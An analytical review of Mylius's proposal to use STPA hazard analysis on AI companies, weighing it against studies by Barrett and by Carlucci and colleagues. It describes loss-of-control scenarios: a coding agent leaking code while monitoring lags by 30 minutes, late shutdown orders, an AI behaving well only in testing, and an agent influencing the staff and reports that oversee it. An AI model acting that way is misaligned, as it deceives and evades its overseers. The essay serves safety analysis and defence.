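Mylius claims that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured methods may miss. His example doesn't test two larger claims that readers could easily confuse with this one: that STPA finds hazards nobody had thought of, and that it finds more than other systematic methods do.

The 18 hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed the company already had. He does not report adding any at stage 3, where STPA can reveal missing hazards. He did not try another systematic method on the same system, and no second analyst repeated the work.

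Mylius calls a number of the causal factors his example produces novel, but he is comparing them with the safety-case sketch for the same scenario, which he acknowledges "was not intended to be exhaustive". He doesn't list the sketch's causes beside his own, so readers can't tell how many of his are new. The sketch's writers may also have known about causes they left out. A workshop that included someone from the safety team could well have raised the danger that research leaders would resist a shutdown.

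The example shows that an analyst using STPA can find specific and plausible causes of harm, from a software bug to a lack of authority, but not that people working without STPA would have missed them.

### Reasons to expect an advantage

Mylius also gives general reasons why STPA should do well on systems like this one, including that its control structure shows people, software and organisational processes in one diagram. In his scenario about unreliable human review, one contributing factor is technical and another is human, and each might look acceptable to the specialist responsible for it. The software team may not worry about a weakness in the screening because a person checks the results, and the reviewer may not worry because the software has already screened them. Seeing both in the same diagram gives an analyst a reason to ask what happens when each relies on the other.

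Another reason is that the analyst doesn't have to start from a failure. The late shutdown involves no broken part, but the analyst finds it by asking the four questions about every command on the map, including those that everyone trusts. This is probably Mylius's best argument, because the method doesn't depend on someone happening to think of the hazard.

Mylius adds that analysts can apply the method at several levels of detail. A company may have one group that tests software and another that sets policy, but nobody responsible for problems that involve both. A shutdown command that works perfectly would still be useless if the people holding it lacked the authority to use it.

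STPA probably has an advantage over open-ended discussion, but its advantage over other structured methods is less clear. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design and asks how each part could depart from its intended behaviour, using prompts such as "no", "more" and "late". An analyst using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could list "acts too late" as a failure of the shutdown procedure, but only if they had counted the procedure as a component. An analyst using STPA is more likely to include the procedure because they start by asking who directs whom. How much difference this makes in practice would have to be tested.

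### The evidence on rival methods

The most direct evidence would come from separate teams using STPA and FMEA on the same system. Neither Mylius's paper nor the two later AI studies that build on it includes such a comparison. Mylius cites work from aviation, rail and the car industry to show that engineers have adopted STPA widely, not that it found more causes of harm than another method.

Barrett and colleagues write that, outside AI, STPA has identified hazards that other common and less structured methods did not. They cite a 2012 book by Nancy Leveson, one of the method's developers, but do not describe the cases. Their claim is also about less structured methods, so even if it is right, it does not show how STPA compares with a careful FMEA.

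Advocates of STPA often argue from theory. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools, most of them 50 to 70 years old, assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. This is a good reason to suspect that the older tools miss some causes. But an experienced team may compensate for a tool's weaknesses, and only a trial can show how often that happens.

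Carlucci and colleagues also chose their methods on theoretical grounds. They considered fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and FMEA, and set them all aside without running them. Their main objection, like Leveson and Thomas's, is that these methods focus on component failures. They may be right, but their study can't show that FMEA would have missed anything they found.

A company might object that its existing process is good enough. Mylius repeats his point that the coverage of an unsystematic process is hard to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives his doubts some support, finding that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management. But STPA can't prove its own coverage either. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee a complete list.

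STPA produces a record that other people can check. A reviewer can see that research leadership is missing from a control structure, whereas the minutes of a workshop may not reveal who or what the participants overlooked. Easier checking and updating are a reasonable argument for adopting STPA even where coverage is already adequate, but that argument is separate from the claim that the method finds more causes.

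### Two later studies of AI systems

In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues used STPA's account of control loops to build a table of ways people could lose control of an AI system. They chose a simple loop in which human controllers oversee a process that contains an AI, and considered only the period when the system is in operation. For each part of the loop, they asked how an AI could contribute to a flaw in the controllers' decisions, their beliefs, the process itself, or the channels carrying commands and feedback.

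The paper has a table of 16 loss scenarios, which analysts are supposed to use as prompts at stage 4. In one scenario, controllers know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to because their organisation depends on it. In another, they underestimate what the AI can do and rely on safeguards meant for a weaker one. A second version of the table runs from cause to effect, and Mylius expects it to interest people who work on AI governance.

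Many of the table's entries, such as an AI that behaves well only during testing, were already familiar from the AI safety literature. The table is useful because it connects these worries to particular parts of a control loop, where an analyst can look for them. It is weaker as evidence that STPA discovers causes. Barrett and colleagues, who wrote the table, tried it on a case they invented, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They reported that many of the rows applied. They did not compare their framework with any other and do not claim that it is the best.

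Carlucci and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison, because they applied three systematic methods to the same internal coding agent. They used STPA, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which analysts use to find gaps in a description of how a system should work, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which they use to examine how everyday variation in one activity affects others. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real deployment, so they reconstructed a typical AI company from safety frameworks, technical reports, legislation and other public material.

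| Method | What the analyst asks | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Is the intended system of oversight complete and consistent? | About 50 points to resolve. For example, the published material describes a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it |
| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe, and why? | 22 unsafe control actions, including an order to stop the agent that comes too late |
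| FRAM | How could ordinary variation weaken controls that work as designed? | Four patterns, including one in which several safeguards slacken together under the same pressures |

The late stop that Carlucci and colleagues attribute to slow procedures and late warnings closely resembles Mylius's late shutdown. Drawing on public information, they report that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents had a delay of 30 minutes. If a 15-minute limit on suspending the deployment started only after such an alert, the agent could keep working for 45 minutes after an attempted leak. Time limits should therefore run from the event rather than the alert.

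Carlucci and colleagues also identified late shutdown as a cause of harm, but this is weak confirmation of Mylius's finding. They had read his paper, and STPA requires every analyst who lists a shutdown command to ask what happens if it comes late. The agreement shows that the method reliably directs attention to this problem, but it provides little evidence about whether analysts using another method would have overlooked it.

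The differences between the three methods may matter more. Using STECA, the researchers found gaps in the information about who holds authority, which they would otherwise have had to fill with assumptions when drawing their STPA control structure. FRAM led them to consider what can happen when a company replaces its model overnight but leaves the monitoring calibrated to the old one. A company that used only STPA might give such problems less attention. The findings did overlap somewhat. The STPA results also include staff who gradually stop reacting to warnings after many harmless ones, which is close to the slackening found with FRAM. The study can't rank the methods, because the same researchers ran them in parallel and did not report how many causes only one method had found.

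Carlucci and colleagues conclude that all three methods produced findings that analysing the model alone would not have. This is convincing, but the comparison is an easy one, since no test of a model's abilities could reveal who in the company may order a shutdown. A workshop about the whole deployment would have been a harder comparison.

The researchers also acknowledge that they have not confirmed that any of the problems occur in a real company, and that they did not rank them by severity or likelihood because they lacked the data. They say that their use of a language model may have influenced which loss scenarios they considered. They discarded two of their FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

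Neither study is a fully independent check on Mylius. Both groups thank him for his advice or comments, and Sean Fillingham is an author of both papers. Fillingham has also argued for the approach in a blog post, *Why failure based thinking is not enough for AI safety*, where he presents STPA's questions as a way to bring out a different category of risk. The findings may still be right, but people who doubted the method might have tried harder to find the same causes without it.

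### Dependence on the analyst's judgement

Mylius expects critics to call STPA subjective because it produces descriptions instead of numbers. He replies that data on frontier AI risks are sparse and that quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events. Carlucci and colleagues give a fuller version of this argument. To estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system, an analyst would need a standard way to divide the event into steps, a record of past cases and reliable tests of how models tend to behave. They argue that there is no standard way to divide the event, there have been no catastrophic cases, and the tests are still too immature.

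The reply is weaker where data exist. Carlucci and colleagues note that researchers have built quantitative models of AI misuse in cyberattacks, using an established catalogue of attack methods and decades of threat intelligence. A company worried about code theft could draw on some of the same experience, even if it had never seen an AI agent attempt one.

Mylius does not address the more serious problem, that two analysts may reach different results from the same information. His analysis and that of Carlucci and colleagues show how this can happen. Both concern a coding agent inside an AI company, but Carlucci and colleagues' much smaller map has no command to reset the agent between tasks, so they had no occasion to consider a failed reset. They deliberately chose a simple map, which was adequate for their purpose, but a company that used it to support a safety case would miss this possible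 failure.

Better procedures can reduce the variation. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, intends his classes of loss scenario to help new practitioners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. But these classes can't make up for a controller left out of the control structure at stage 2. The most useful precaution is probably to have two people draw the control structure separately and then explain the differences to each other. This takes much less work than repeating the whole analysis, and it catches omissions before they affect every later stage.

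### An agent that acts on its overseers

Another objection is that AI differs from the systems Leveson's approach usually deals with. A former risk modeller at AISI, who praises the approach, argues this in *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book. A capable AI "can in principle act back on any level" of the hierarchy meant to control it. It might influence the staff who supervise it, the company's research or even public debate about regulation. The modeller thinks this could turn safety engineering into a security problem, with an opponent that responds to the defenders' actions.

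Mylius does not include this among his objections, although two of his four loss scenarios involve an agent that works against a safeguard. Some of STPA's rules help when someone may be trying to cause a loss. Analysts assume worst-case conditions, and they keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a backup exists.

When analysts decide what to fix, they might give a low priority to a scenario that requires three unlikely things to happen at once. That makes sense if the three are independent accidents, but an agent that wanted the outcome might cause all three. Unlike a faulty sensor, such an agent can also change its approach after the company adds a safeguard. Analysts should therefore avoid discarding scenarios because they seem improbable, and should repeat stages 3 and 4 after any important change to the safeguards.

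They should also check where each controller's information comes from. If the safety team relies on reports that the agent can influence, it needs an independent source before it makes an important decision. STPA is good for finding this dependence because the map shows every feedback channel. A red team should investigate whether a capable agent could exploit it, since red teams can test the safeguards instead of reasoning about them.

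Barrett and colleagues defend STPA more generally. They write that it already deals with organisations whose members may deceive one another, and that analysts have applied it to cases where a weaker intelligence controls a much greater one, as when a chief executive runs an organisation of thousands of people. They admit that an AI may differ in speed and in the scale at which it can deceive. The comparison also favours the method because employees have different interests and can report one another, while many copies of one model might share the same goals.

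STPA might be useful even for an AI that nobody could control. Trying to draw an effective control structure might show the designers that none exists, and that they should therefore not build the system. But this depends on the analysts recognising that their safeguards would fail. If they underestimated the AI, they could produce a plausible diagram that gave them false confidence. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework can cover very advanced AI.

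### Citations and wider interest

Barrett and colleagues later cited Mylius's paper as a demonstration that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. His example doesn't support that claim because it includes no comparison with such methods. They also described the example as a leak made possible by backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, but Mylius lists backdoors as a separate hazard from the one he analyzes. Carlucci and colleagues cited him more narrowly, as earlier work on the loss of intellectual property.

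All three papers came out of fellowships or similar research programmes, and none analyses a real deployment using a company's internal information. The citations therefore show that Mylius has influenced other researchers who study AI companies from outside, but not that an AI company has adopted his proposal.

Interest in STPA is broader than interest in Mylius's paper, and older. Carlucci and colleagues point to references to STPA in aviation and automotive standards, and to a standard for all industries that the engineering association SAE International published in March 2025. In AI safety, the forum post *Capture today's market, capture tomorrow's game board* was written to bring STPA to the attention of alignment researchers before Mylius's paper appeared. The former AISI risk modeller reports that in 2024, the year before the paper, the institute used one of Leveson's generic diagrams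 as a starting point for some of its work on loss of control.
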